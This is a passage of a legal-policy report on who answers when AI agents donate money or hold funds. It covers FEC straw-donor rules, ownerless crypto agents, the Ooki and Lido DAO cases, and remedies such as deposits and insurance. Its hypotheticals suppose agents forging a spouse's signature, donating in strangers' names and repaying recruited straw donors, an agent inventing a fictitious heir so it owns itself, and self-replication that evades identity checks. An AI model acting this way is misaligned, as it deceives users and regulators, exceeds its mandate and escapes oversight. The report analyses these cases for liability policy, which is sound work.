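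The FEC may soon regain its quorum. In February 2026 President Trump announced two nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, and a Senate committee advanced them on a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on 7 December (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). Both nominees are Republicans and would join two Democrats (NOTUS, *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question*). With only four members, the FEC would need a unanimous vote to open any investigation, so a restored quorum would not necessarily produce a different result in a case like matter 8110.

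### The inquiry into donation platforms

On 24 April 2025, as the FEC was losing its quorum, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the Attorney General to investigate whether people were using online fundraising platforms to make straw donations or foreign contributions. He asked for a report within 180 days.

The memorandum named ActBlue but not WinRed, and Democrats called it an attack on their party's fundraising. It cited a House investigation that found at least 22 "significant fraud campaigns" on ActBlue in recent years, nearly half with a foreign connection. That is a reason to look closely at the platform's checks, but the figure counts schemes that ActBlue itself detected and does not show how much illegal money reached candidates. Some of the schemes may also have been run by thieves testing stolen card numbers with small donations, a common problem for charities, rather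 than by donors trying to evade contribution limits.

Platforms are a natural place to look for false names because donors never meet anyone from the campaign. The restaurant owner could enter four employees' details in a few minutes and pay for every gift with one card. A platform that compared names with card numbers might notice this, but it would have more trouble if the owner used four prepaid cards, which need not carry anyone's name. If the owner gave the employees cash and they donated with their own cards, the name, address and card would all match, and the platform would have no sign that the money came from someone else.

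## Who is the donor when an AI agent gives the money?

In *I Donated to Sherrod Brown via ChatGPT* (2025), Matt Hodges describes asking ChatGPT Agent to give $50 to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat running for the Senate in Ohio. The agent found Brown's website, clicked the $50 button and went through the payment pages on ActBlue. When it reached a form asking for more information about the donor, it handed control back to Hodges, who checked the page and finished the donation. He paid with a virtual card that expired after one charge.

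Hodges suspects that ChatGPT Agent could have made the donation without him, though he didn't test this. According to OpenAI, the agent stayed logged in to websites between sessions. He imagines that if he had already signed in to an ActBlue account with a saved card, the agent would have charged it. He would then have had no chance to check whether the gift was $50 or $500, whether it would repeat, or whether a malicious page had tricked the agent into giving to Jon Husted, Brown's Republican opponent.

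If the agent had finished the job correctly, Hodges would still have been the donor, because he supplied the money and chose the candidate and the amount. The main difference would be when he made the decision. Under the FEC's rules, in eCFR's *Contribution and Expenditure Limitations and Prohibitions*, an electronic contribution dates from the moment "the contributor authorizes the transaction", which Hodges did when he completed the form. If the agent had completed it, his only authorisation would have been an instruction in a chat window. That seems sufficient when the instruction names the candidate and the amount. Donation forms also generally ask donors to confirm that they are citizens or permanent residents and are giving their own money, and the software would have given those answers for him.

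The mistakes Hodges worried about would have had different results. A $500 gift would have been within the legal limit, so he would have had to ask the campaign for a refund. Monthly gifts of $50 would have passed $200 in total with the fifth payment, and the campaign would then have had to report his name. A gift to Husted would be hard to call Hodges's contribution, since Hodges had authorised a gift to the other side.

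### Software is not a person

The ban on giving in another's name applies to a "person". The FEC's definition, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 11. Federal Elections § 11.100.10 Person*, covers individuals, partnerships, committees, corporations, labour organisations and other groups of persons. Software is not on the list, so an AI agent can be neither a donor nor a conduit. If a user gives an AI agent $500 to donate, the money legally goes straight from the user to the campaign.

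If a campaign lists "ChatGPT" as the source of a gift, the ban on giving in the name of another person might not literally apply, because ChatGPT is not a person. The campaign would still have filed a false report, because it has to identify the person who gave.

An investigator therefore has to look at the user, the provider, the campaign, and anyone whose name or money the agent used. No court appears to have done this for a gift that an AI agent made, so much of the analysis is inferred from cases about people.

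| What the AI agent does | What existing law settles | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Gives $50 in the user's name, as instructed | The user is the donor | Typing the instruction authorises the gift |
| Gives $20,000 in the user's name after a vague instruction | The gift exceeds the limit, and the campaign may not keep the excess | The user, and not only the campaign, has broken the rule |
| Gives the user's money in strangers' names | A person who does this deliberately breaks the ban, and the strangers do not | A user who foresaw nothing has "made" the gifts |
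| Recruits ten people to give and repays them | Recruits who know they will be repaid break the ban | The recruiting counts as the user's act |
| Gives money it raised from unnamed people | Foreign nationals may not give, even through others | The user is aware of warning signs that only the software saw |

### "Help this candidate win"

Suppose that in April 2026, before a Senate primary, a dentist gives an AI agent access to $20,000 and writes only "help this candidate win". The agent sends all of it to the candidate in the dentist's name.

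The $3,500 limit applies separately to the primary and the general election, so the dentist could give one candidate at most $7,000, as Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains. That limit applied until the election of 3 November 2026. The FEC publishes the next limit in early 2027, and it will apply to gifts from 4 November 2026. Since the limit follows consumer prices, it is very unlikely to fall, and no plausible increase would allow $20,000.

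The campaign's treasurer can count $3,500 towards each election, tell the dentist, and refund the other $13,000. The treasurer may also ask whether the gift was joint. If the dentist is married and both spouses sign a statement within 60 days, the couple can give $14,000. An AI agent that answers the dentist's email could reply "yes, it was from both of us" and sign for a spouse who knew nothing. It would then have made a gift in another person's name while trying to fix the first mistake.

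The dentist probably made an excessive contribution personally, though this is less certain. The money was the dentist's, and the stated purpose of the instruction was to influence an election, which is the purpose in the statute's definition of a contribution. The rule on donors also does not include the word "knowingly," and the law firm Perkins Coie advises that donors, as well as campaigns, are responsible for staying within the limits. The FEC would have little reason to pursue a donor if the campaign promptly returned the money.

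The instruction could have been carried out lawfully, since a super PAC may accept $20,000 or any other sum. A cleverer agent might instead have given the candidate $7,000 and split the remaining $13,000 among three ordinary PACs that support the same candidate. Each may take $5,000 a year from one person, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The FEC's rules forbid such a split if the donor gives "with the knowledge that a substantial portion" will go to that candidate for the same election. The agent would have picked the PACs for that reason, but the dentist might never have heard of them, so a rule that depends on the donor's knowledge works poorly when the donor has delegated the choice.

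### Strangers' names

Suppose the agent reads about the limit and tries to get around it by giving $3,500 in the dentist's name and the other $16,500 in the names of five strangers, $3,300 each.

People have been accused for years of donating under other people's names, without AI agents being involved. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Investigates Unlawful Straw Donor and Foreign Contributions* (2025) alleges that donors split large gifts among individuals "without their consent or knowledge", often paying with gift cards or prepaid cards. Inside Investigator's *Acting Blue* reports that five people signed affidavits saying that FEC records of their donations were wrong. In the usual scheme, though, whoever supplies the money knows that other people's names are being used.

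If a human aide had done this with the dentist's money and without permission, the aide would have broken the ban, and the dentist would look more like a victim. When software does it, the only person left to blame is the dentist, who never thought of using anyone else's name.

The FEC has a fair argument that the dentist "made" the five gifts, since the ban on making them does not contain the word "knowingly". The dentist supplied the money and wanted to influence the election, and courts are likely to regard the AI agent as the dentist's tool.

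The dentist can answer that they did not attribute the money to anyone, and that they authorised a purpose, not these transactions. The rule that users are responsible for what their tools do mostly protects people who relied on the tool's actions, such as a shop that shipped an order. The campaign did not rely on the agent's actions in that way when it took the money.

The dentist could also point to the FEC's rule on minors. People aged 17 or under may contribute only if they decide to "knowingly and voluntarily", the money is their own, and nobody else controls the gift. A lawyer might argue that these conditions define what makes anyone's gift their own. The FEC could reply that it wrote them only for minors, which seems the more natural reading.

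A court could name the dentist as the donor without deciding that the dentist deserves a penalty. The campaign needs to know whose money it holds, and the only sensible answer is the dentist's, since the five strangers gave nothing.

### Ten people, repaid

In another version, the agent emails ten of the dentist's acquaintances, asks each to give $2,000 in their own name, and repays them from the $20,000. This is the arrangement in *O'Donnell*, except that software carries it out.

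The ten recruits risk liability whatever the dentist knew, because a recruit who expects repayment has knowingly let their name be used for someone else's contribution. According to vLex's *Fed. Election Com'n v. John A. Dramesi for Congress Committee* (1986), a "knowing" standard in election law requires only an intent to act, not knowledge that the act is illegal. A recruit could therefore owe a civil penalty without knowing about the ban.

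Whether the dentist directed the recruits depends more on whether the agent's emails count as the dentist's own than on the dispute in *Lewicki* about how far a source must direct a conduit. The dentist never spoke to the recruits, but the agent emailed them to ask for specific gifts and promise repayment. If those emails count as the dentist's, they are direction on either side's reading. Otherwise, the dentist directed nobody, because an instruction to software is not a suggestion to a recruit.

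The three commissioners' test from matter 7464 would probably protect the dentist, because it requires a person to solicit and repay "knowingly". On a Commission with only four members, a single commissioner who accepted that test could stop an investigation.

The dentist's position gets worse if they find out after the ten people have given but before the agent has repaid them. A dentist who then lets the repayments go ahead is knowingly reimbursing straw donors. It would be safer to stop the payments, tell the campaign what happened and ask it to refund the gifts. The ten people gave their own money, so refunds would leave them no worse off.

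### What the dentist knew

The penalty depends heavily on the dentist's state of mind. For the $20,000 that passed through the recruits, the ordinary civil maximum is $24,885, under eCFR's *Civil Penalties*. If the violation was knowing and wilful, the range is $60,000 to $200,000, and prosecutors could seek up to two years in prison.

Willfulness in this area means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors usually infer it from attempts to hide the money, and using false names is about as clear an attempt as they could find. But that inference depends on the accused having chosen the names. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* similarly concludes that no human acts "knowingly" or "willfully" in other crimes that AI agents might commit, and that someone who failed to catch the agent's errors is at worst negligent, which is not enough for criminal liability.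 Making the user criminally liable for the agent's conduct would also raise constitutional objections, because due process generally requires some personal blame.

Gervais and Nay see missing intent as less of a problem. As Jones Walker summarises their argument, courts have never been able to see into a defendant's mind, so they infer intent from conduct, impute it to companies, and sometimes construct it to serve a policy. Inference would work well against some users. If a person reads about the $3,500 limit and then types "make sure all $20,000 reaches the campaign", the chat log is good evidence of intent. Imputation helps less, because courts treat a company as knowing what its employees know, and here nobody knew about the names.

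*Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, by Abbott and Sarch, explores the more radical option of holding the AI itself criminally liable when no human criminal can be identified. This would do little for election law, because voters would still not know who paid, and the software has no money of its own to pay a fine.

Wilful blindness is prosecutors' most promising theory under current law. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that people count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A dentist who sees the alert "entering donor 3 of 5" and then switches off alerts might qualify. But switching off alerts is also an ordinary way to use an AI agent, so a jury would have to decide whether the dentist did it to avoid learning the truth or for convenience. The dentist must also have believed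 it highly probable that this agent was using false names, not just that AI agents sometimes break rules. Prosecutors would still need to show that the dentist knew such gifts were illegal.

A recklessness standard would make more users liable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses users' liability under UK law, suggests that courts may expect more of users as the dangers of AI agents become common knowledge. Falling well below normal industry practice might then amount to recklessness. Under that standard, someone who gave an agent $20,000 and a political goal with no restrictions could be liable even without suspecting anything. But the higher US penalties require a "knowing and willful" violation, so Congress would have to change the statute to apply them to reckless users.

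A recklessness standard could also discourage lawful gifts to candidates, which the First Amendment protects, because donors would be unsure how closely they had to supervise their software. Ayres and Balkin favour objective standards partly because software has no liberty that the law might chill, but that reason does not apply to human donors.

Strict civil liability has the best support in the statute's text, at least for the lower penalties. The statute, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, does not require any particular state of mind for the ordinary civil penalty. Roll Call's *To Err Is Human Except in Campaign Finance* (2011) describes a settlement in which a man named St. John and his company paid $55,000 even though the FEC had found no reason to believe that they acted knowingly and wilfully. Strict liability would also remove any advantage in not checking what an agent does.

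*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum discussion, compares AI agents to farm animals, whose owners pay for the damage the animals do. One participant replies that the owner of a straying cow pays the neighbour but is not guilty of trespassing. That limit is sensible for an AI agent's donations too, so the dentist could have to correct the record and perhaps pay a penalty without being guilty of a crime.

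But strict liability would treat a user who set careful limits the same as one who set none, and it might punish the dentist for a design choice that only the provider could have changed. The commissioners who read "knowingly" into the ban would reject it. Wealthy donors could also see a penalty capped at roughly the amount of the gift as a fee. The most defensible version would make users correct the record regardless of what they knew, and penalize only those who ignored a warning or set no limits on a large sum. The FEC could already do much of this by choosing which cases to pursue and how large a settlement to seek.

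### Money from unnamed people

Suppose instead that the agent runs a social media account supporting the candidate. It collects $3,000 from 300 followers, identified only by their usernames, and gives the money to the campaign in the dentist's name. The total is below the limit, so the only problem is the source of the money.

If the followers paid because the account asked them to help the candidate, they are the true sources and the dentist is a conduit. If they instead sent tips because they liked the account's jokes, and the agent later decided to donate the tips, the money probably became the dentist's before it was donated. An investigator would need to read the appeal to know why the followers paid.

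The law strictly limits anonymous donations. Under eCFR's *Contributions in the name of another; cash contributions*, a campaign may use only $50 of each anonymous cash gift for election purposes. That rule covers only cash, but it suggests how a court might view $3,000 given under usernames.

The standard is stricter for foreign money. Nobody may knowingly solicit or accept a contribution from a foreign national, and the FEC's definition of "knowingly" for this ban includes being aware of facts that would lead a reasonable person to ask about the source and failing to ask. The FEC lists a foreign address and a transfer from a foreign bank among such facts. Someone who ignores these signs can be liable without knowing where the money came from.

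This solves only half of the problem of the missing human decision. If 40 of the 300 payments came from foreign banks, a reasonable person would have asked about them. But the definition still requires a person to be aware of the facts, and here the agent processed those details and the dentist never saw them. A court might hold that users are aware of anything in a log they could open at any time, but that would stretch the meaning of "aware". The FEC could close the gap by rule once it again has enough members to make one.

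Foreign nationals also may not take part, even indirectly, in another person's decisions about contributions. If the agent polled its followers on which candidate to support, and some of them voted from abroad, those voters may have broken the rule even if every dollar was American. Someone might argue that an AI agent from a foreign company also takes part in the decision when it picks the candidate. That seems too broad for a general-purpose model, but it would fairly describe one that a foreign company had trained to favour a party.

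### The provider

The provider is not the donor in any of these cases, since it supplied no money and had no stake in the election. The FEC also cannot easily pursue the provider for helping, because after the *Swallow* decision the agency removed its rule against helping someone give in another's name (FEC, 2023).

The difference between making a donation and helping with one mattered in the case against David Rivera, a former congressman whom the FEC accused of secretly funding another candidate's campaign through an associate. According to the FEC (2024), the trial court at first found that the agency had alleged only that he helped, noting that the complaint did not accuse him of using a false name or of making donations without the candidate's knowledge. The court later found him liable for a scheme worth nearly $76,000, but an appeals court vacated that judgment in July 2024.

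A provider's system types the false names, so the FEC could allege that the provider acted directly. But the FEC would have to explain how a company makes a contribution when the money is someone else's and the company has no wish to influence the election. Criminal law does punish aiding, though only if the provider meant to help.

The FEC still forbids anyone to knowingly provide "substantial assistance" in making or soliciting a foreign contribution. A provider that ignored signs of foreign money could therefore face a claim that it would not face in the cases of the five strangers or the ten recruits.

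A provider would also take on risk if it held the money or chose the candidates. Suppose a company collected users' money and let its AI agent choose the candidates who were best on climate policy. A conduit that has a say in choosing the recipient also counts as a contributor, so the company might have contributed to each candidate, which corporations may not do. The risk is much smaller if the user names the candidate and the payment goes straight from the user's card to the campaign.

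Mukherjee and Chang would hold developers responsible more often. They consider software that creates other AI agents to do parts of a task without showing the user. If the developer's design hides this work, they argue, the user's failure to step in does not excuse the developer. Their argument fits the example of the ten recruits well if a hidden sub-agent wrote to each of them and the dentist saw only "outreach complete". But they draw on copyright doctrines that make companies liable for encouraging or contributing to other people's violations, and since *Swallow* the FEC has had no equivalent for gifts in another's name.

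The party best able to prevent false names therefore has the least reason to do so. A provider could stop its AI agent from entering any donor's name except the user's, and have it ask the user before making a gift that would exceed the limit. O'Keefe and colleagues argue for designing AI agents to obey the law, and the ban on false donor names would be one of the easier laws to build in. Congress would probably have to act before the FEC could penalise a provider for leaving out these safeguards.

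### The campaign that takes the money

A campaign breaks the ban only if it knows that a gift came in someone else's name. With the ten recruits, it would see ten real people with ten real cards. Gifts from five strangers on a single card are more suspicious, and a treasurer who notices the match should investigate.

Campaigns also use software to process donations, so the question of who knew what can arise on both sides. If a campaign's system flags donations under five names from one card and nobody reads the flag, the campaign has roughly the same defence as the dentist. That defence is weaker for a campaign, because FEC rules already require campaigns to screen the donations they receive, and a campaign that ignores its own warnings looks close to wilful blindness.

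A campaign must ask questions when there are warning signs that a donation is foreign, but the signs are easy to miss. PBS's *Trump wants to investigate Democrats' fundraising. But his own campaign has issues* describes a $5,000 gift to Donald Trump through WinRed from a businessman who lives in China, according to his LinkedIn profile, and is a Chinese national, according to French filings. The donation listed a La Quinta Inn in California as his address. The gift would have been lawful if he was a permanent resident of the United States, but the address would not have prompted anyone to check. An AI agent that paid with a virtual card from an American bank and entered its user's American address could hide a foreign source just as well, even if no one told it to.

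## Who answers when no owner can be found?

If an AI agent holds its own money and nobody can identify a person or company behind it, the people it harms may have no one to sue. American courts have found responsible people behind organisations that run on code, but those organisations had founders, employees or voting members, and an ownerless agent might have none of these. This problem is still mostly hypothetical, because the AI agents known to have held large sums had identifiable people close to them.

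### How an AI agent can lose its owner

When an AI agent pays by card, the bank knows the cardholder and the provider usually knows the user. But anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet, which is a pair of cryptographic keys, without showing identification. Whoever holds the private key can spend the money, and in a self-custodied wallet, no bank or exchange keeps that key for the user. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) explains that balances belong to pseudonymous addresses and that no central authority can halt a payment. Payments are public, though, so investigators can sometimes follow the money to an exchange that has checked a customer's identity.

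The user normally has the private key and can empty the wallet at any time. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes hardware that removes this control. The AI agent runs in a sealed part of a processor and generates a key there that nobody can extract, including the person who deployed the agent. The agent pays for its computing out of what it earns. If the money runs out, the agent stops, but a stranger could restart it decades later by sending more.

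*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, by the law professor Frank Fagan (2026), lists three ways an AI agent can lose its link to its owner. The owner may lose track of it, as people lose a pet that has no tag. The agent may create another agent that carries no information about where it came from. Or the owner may hide the connection to avoid tax or liability. The link can also be lost when an owner dies or an organisation that owns the software breaks up.

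These cases create different legal problems. An anonymous deployer could be sued if identified. A known deployer who dies leaves an estate, but heirs who lack the key cannot stop the software. When one AI agent hires another, several known people may be involved, each with a plausible reason to blame someone else.

One agent could hire another without either knowing whom the other works for. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes how the hiring agent would pay into a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract releases the money once the other agent submits proof of the work. Neither agent has to reveal a human sponsor, which Xu counts as an advantage.

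### What has happened so far

Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024, comes closest to the ownerless agent. Hu and Fangting report that its AI agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents. According to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), no human can stop them. The experiment is good evidence that software can keep and spend money beyond anyone's control, but weaker evidence that no one is responsible for what the agents do, since somebody chose to launch it.

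The sums are larger where people are more closely involved. Truth Terminal's tokens were worth more than $1 million, but Andy Ayrey managed the wallet. Much of what companies market as autonomous investing is less autonomous than the name suggests. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined ten crypto investment projects and found that only three actively traded pooled funds. One of the three, Alpha Arena, held $42,400 of its own money on 30 November 2025. Another project, TrueNorth, suggests trades but needs the user's approval to make them.

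An AI agent that copied itself onto new computers would be much harder to trace. In August, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) reported in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that existing models could copy themselves on the same machine but could not manage the whole process on outside servers, partly because cloud providers check their customers' identity. In November, Blycha and colleagues, citing research that Anthropic published in October, warned that models may soon be able to replicate without data centres. Models that did so would avoid cloud providers' identity checks.

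### Where the usual tests lead

Suppose someone deploys an AI agent that sells websites. Fifty small firms each pay it $2,000 in cryptocurrency in advance. The agent passes the work and the money to other AI agents, which deliver nothing usable, and the customers lose $100,000. The agent's wallet holds only a $10,000 deposit it posted to reassure customers.

The rules in earlier sections assign responsibility based on who used the software, who controlled it, who benefited or where the money came from. The table applies each test to three versions of the case.

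| Test | The deployer is anonymous | The deployer died before the sales, and the key is sealed in hardware | The agents that took the money have different operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The deployer, whose name nobody knows | Perhaps nobody, since a dead person is not using anything | The seller's deployer, and arguably every operator |
| Control | The deployer, if they kept the key | Nobody | Each operator controls one agent, and nobody controls the chain |
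| Benefit | Whoever owns the address that received the profit | Perhaps nobody, if the agent spent its income on running itself | Everyone whose agent took a fee |
| Source of the money | The 50 customers | The 50 customers | The 50 customers |

Here, tracing the money to its source leads back to the victims, so it doesn't identify who is responsible. That test is useful for political contributions because the law's purpose there is to identify who is paying. Kolt proposes allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it, but this works only if the possible parties are known.

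An anonymous user is mainly a problem for investigators. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that a user can hide behind a shell company or a proxy, or run an open-source model that requires no account, which would make even the original prompts hard to find.

Fagan applies an old rule of property law called accession, under which a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, to agents that create other agents. In Fagan's example, a company tells an AI agent to "generate profit", and the agent sets up a separate business. The company would own that business, and a court could hold the company strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault, even if it could not have foreseen losing control. Fagan contrasts this with the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without instructions.

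Fagan's answer is better, because otherwise the easiest way to escape responsibility would be to let software multiply. But a court can apply accession, the rule that gives a calf to the cow's owner, only if it can trace an agent to the one that produced it. Accession also works best for copies and offspring. If the website seller instead hired existing agents that belonged to other people, a court would have to sort out a chain of contractors.

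### Ooki DAO: nobody came to court

Courts have faced a similar difficulty with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups whose members hold tokens, usually vote with them, and use smart contracts to carry out their decisions. People sometimes set up a DAO hoping that no one will be legally in charge.

The company bZeroX ran software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 it handed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, which kept offering the same trades and collecting fees. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued the DAO in 2022 for running an unregistered trading business. The CFTC alleged that the founders had transferred control to escape regulation.

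No member of Ooki DAO came forward to defend the case. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer's explanation that anyone who did so would have revealed themselves as a member and might have been personally liable. Outside groups filed briefs arguing that the DAO could not be a defendant, but the judge disagreed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" that could break the Commodity Exchange Act.

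The court imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered it to take down its website. The order also covered the companies that provided web hosting and domain names, according to the CFTC (2023). In a separate administrative order, the agency had found that the two founders, as members of the DAO, were liable for its debts.

The ruling is a limited precedent because a court that enters a default judgment assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. For ownerless agents, it is probably more useful as an example of how a court can give orders to identifiable companies that the software depends on, even when no defendant appears. Hu and Fangting expect ownerless agents to be controlled in much the same way, with websites delisting them and issuers of stablecoins (tokens tied to an ordinary currency) freezing their money. If the website seller had kept its deposit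 in a stablecoin, a freeze could preserve the $10,000 for the customers, but it would not recover the rest.

### Lido DAO: an accidental partnership

Lido, the DAO in the second case, lets people earn rewards for helping to operate the Ethereum blockchain and keeps a share. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money and sued, arguing that the tokens were unregistered securities, according to Dynamis' *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. The founders were abroad or impossible to locate, according to the law firm Winston. Samuels sued the DAO and four investment firms that had bought its tokens: Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz, Dragonfly and Robot Ventures.

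The DAO did not appear in court, but a related company argued on its behalf that Lido was only software. In November 2024 the court rejected this because the complaint described "an entity run by people", with more than 70 employees. It held that Samuels had adequately alleged a general partnership. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners even if they never meant to form a partnership, and each partner can be liable for all of its debts. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* describes similar reasoning by a court in southern California in 2023 about token holders in Ooki's predecessor.

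Nobody has yet had to pay Samuels on this theory, as far as the published rulings show. The 2024 decision only refused to dismiss the case. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the court held that the defendants had waited too long to demand arbitration. It also remains unclear which token holders count as partners. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that every Lido token carries a vote, which could in principle make every holder a partner with unlimited liability.

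### Why an agent's backers may escape

The Lido reasoning depends on people running a business together. Token holders who vote on its policy and expect a share of its revenue look like co-owners, and a public blockchain records their votes. The court's treatment of Robot Ventures suggests that buying tokens alone does not make a firm a partner. Robot Ventures had bought tokens like the other three firms, but Samuels did not allege that it took an active part in managing Lido. According to Midpage's case summary, the court found the partnership claim inadequate only against Robot Ventures.

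Most people who might fund an ownerless agent resemble Robot Ventures more than Paradigm. Someone who buys a token because they like the agent's jokes has no vote over what it does. Marc Andreessen did not obviously become a co-owner of Truth Terminal by sending it Bitcoin. If the website seller had raised its starting money from 200 such people, its customers would have 200 possible defendants and a weak claim against each. Their claims would be stronger if the token paid holders a share of the agent's profits and let them vote on its goals, which is close to what Samuels alleged.

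The people who wrote the software also have a fair defence. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled for the developers of a decentralised exchange, on which buyers and sellers trade directly through smart contracts. Donoho explains that writing code that others use to trade did not make the developers sellers of the tokens. In the criminal cases over Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of crypto payments, prosecutors argued that the defendants kept the service running, not that they had written it. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator is when an AI agent funds, deploys and runs a service by itself. On this reasoning, the website seller may have had an operator until the deployer walked away.

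### Who covers the missing $90,000?

Some proposals for ownerless agents would create a new defendant, some would set money aside in advance, and others would make someone legally responsible by default. If the $10,000 deposit were shared equally among the 50 customers, each would get $200 and still lose $1,800. If claims were instead paid in full in the order they arrived, the first five customers would recover everything and the other 45 would recover nothing.

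Suppose also that investigators find backers who made $25,000 from the agent or, alternatively, find the deployer, who has $40,000.

| Rule | Customers recover | Customers still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit only | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| The agent becomes a company or legal person whose only asset is the deposit | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Deposit, and the backers return their profit | $35,000 | $65,000 |
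| Deposit, and the deployer is liable for the whole loss | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Deposit, and insurance for the rest | $100,000 | $0 |

### Companies without members, and software as a person

Shawn Bayern, who defends treating software as a tool, has also argued that existing company law might let software run a company. A founder would set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that commits it to do whatever the software decides, and then withdraw as its only member. The customers could sue the company by name, and the company could own the wallet, which software cannot do. But Fagan describes such companies as temporary, and it is uncertain whether they remain lawful beyond a 90-day grace period.

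A legislature could instead grant AI agents limited legal personality, so that they could own property and be liable for debts but not, for example, vote. Xu argues for this kind of economic independence because people could not supervise each of millions of agents, and because an agent that needs a human to hold its money remains a tool. Xu accepts, however, that nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine a machine.

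Neither reform would get the customers more money, because a defendant with $10,000 can pay only $10,000. An ordinary company can have just as little, but somebody controls it, and courts sometimes make owners pay when they have abused the company form. Fagan adds that legal personality would not solve the problem of untraceable agents, since an AI agent with debts could create untraceable agents and move its earnings to them. A company without members would still be useful in the narrower case where the software is honest, has assets, and has lost its owner by accident.

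### Deposits that match the risk

A deposit is the only proposal that pays victims without anyone having to find the deployer. It fails in the example because it is too small, since a deployer who planned the whole thing would gain $100,000 and forfeit $10,000. Requiring a $100,000 deposit would solve this, but few honest sellers could afford to lock up as much money as they take in.

Limiting the risk to the size of the deposit would be cheaper. A smart contract could allow the agent no more than five undelivered orders at a time, so that it never owed customers more than $10,000. Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps and transaction limits like this, along with circuit breakers that suspend an agent that starts behaving oddly. Code could enforce the limit even if nobody knew who the seller was. But it is hard to decide when an order counts as delivered. A program can check that a file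 arrived, but whether the website is any good is a matter of judgment, so a dishonest seller could deliver 50 useless pages and keep its deposit.

Xu notes that AI agents start with no assets to post as collateral, and proposes that they stake their reputation instead, with a damaged score as the penalty for default. The score helps customers choose a seller but does not compensate them after a default. An agent that has taken $100,000 can also abandon its wallet and that score and start again with a new wallet.

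Insurance would cover the gap more cheaply than a full deposit. If a seller like this one had a one in 100 chance of losing the whole $100,000 in a year, the expected loss above the deposit would be $900, and the premium might be somewhat more than that. But those odds apply only if failures are accidental. An insurer that cannot tell who is buying the policy must allow for deployers who intend to fail, so it will probably require buyers to identify themselves.

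### Making the deployer or the backers pay

Default liability would make whoever deployed an AI agent responsible for losses it causes, without proof of fault. Deployers would gain nothing by abandoning the agent, because they would be liable even if they no longer controlled it. Someone who sealed the agent's key in hardware would still be responsible, and if a deployer died, their estate might have to pay. Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for deployers an open legal question, including for whoever runs an agent that directs a swarm of others. They warn that strict liability would discourage the use of AI agents if deployers could not manage or insure the risk.

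The rule also falls hardest on people who are easy to find. A small-business owner who deploys an agent under their own name would have to pay the full $100,000, while a swindler using a new, untraceable wallet could avoid paying. That might lead careful people to hide their identities or leave the market, unless customers and payment companies refused to deal with unidentified agents.

Full liability for backers is harder to justify. If the Lido theory applied, a backer who made $5,000 could owe the entire $90,000, because a partner's liability does not depend on the size of their share. Making backers return only what they gained seems fairer when they had no say in what the agent did. But it recovers less, and nothing if the agent had spent all the money.

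Fagan also proposes rules for who should own an untraceable agent's software. If the agent sits on a private server that one firm uses, that firm should own it. If it sits with a large cloud host that has no real control over it, the first person to break its encryption and take custody should own it, much as a hunter owns a captured wild animal. When capture costs more than the agent is worth, the government or a charity could offer a bounty. Laws against hacking would have to change to allow such captures, and a key sealed in hardware might still prevent them.

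Capture would stop the website seller from taking a 51st order and give tax authorities someone to bill. It would do less for the first 50 customers. If the new owner inherited the $100,000 debt, nobody would want to capture the agent without a very large bounty. If the new owner did not inherit it, the customers would still be $90,000 short.

### An heir for every agent

Hu and Fangting explore a way to stop agents from becoming ownerless. Their work is design fiction, written as a draft Ethereum technical standard dated 2035. The imagined standard requires every AI agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When the network receives proof that the owner has died, the heir can claim the agent. If nobody claims it, verified humans vote on a new steward, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool.

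They then raise problems with their own proposal. Bribed witnesses could declare a living owner dead and transfer the agent to a thief. A contract that hands over a valuable agent when a particular person dies also gives someone a reason to kill that person. Extra witnesses and waiting periods would reduce these risks, but they would bring back the notaries and courts that blockchains were meant to make unnecessary.

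The registry cannot stop an AI agent from inventing its own heir. The agent hires people online to pass the identity checks, uses their credentials to create a fictitious person, and names that person as heir in the proper form. When the real owner dies, the registry lists the fictitious heir as a verified human owner, and the agent in effect owns itself.

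## What can identity credentials and registration fix?

Identity credentials and registration can show who set an AI agent to work, what that person approved and which company supplied the software. They would settle many disputes about stolen logins or users who deny placing orders they placed. They would do little for a traveller whose AI agent booked the wrong weekend, because nobody doubts who the traveller is. They would probably do least against people who want to stay hidden, since those people have the most reason to avoid the rules.

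### What a signed mandate records

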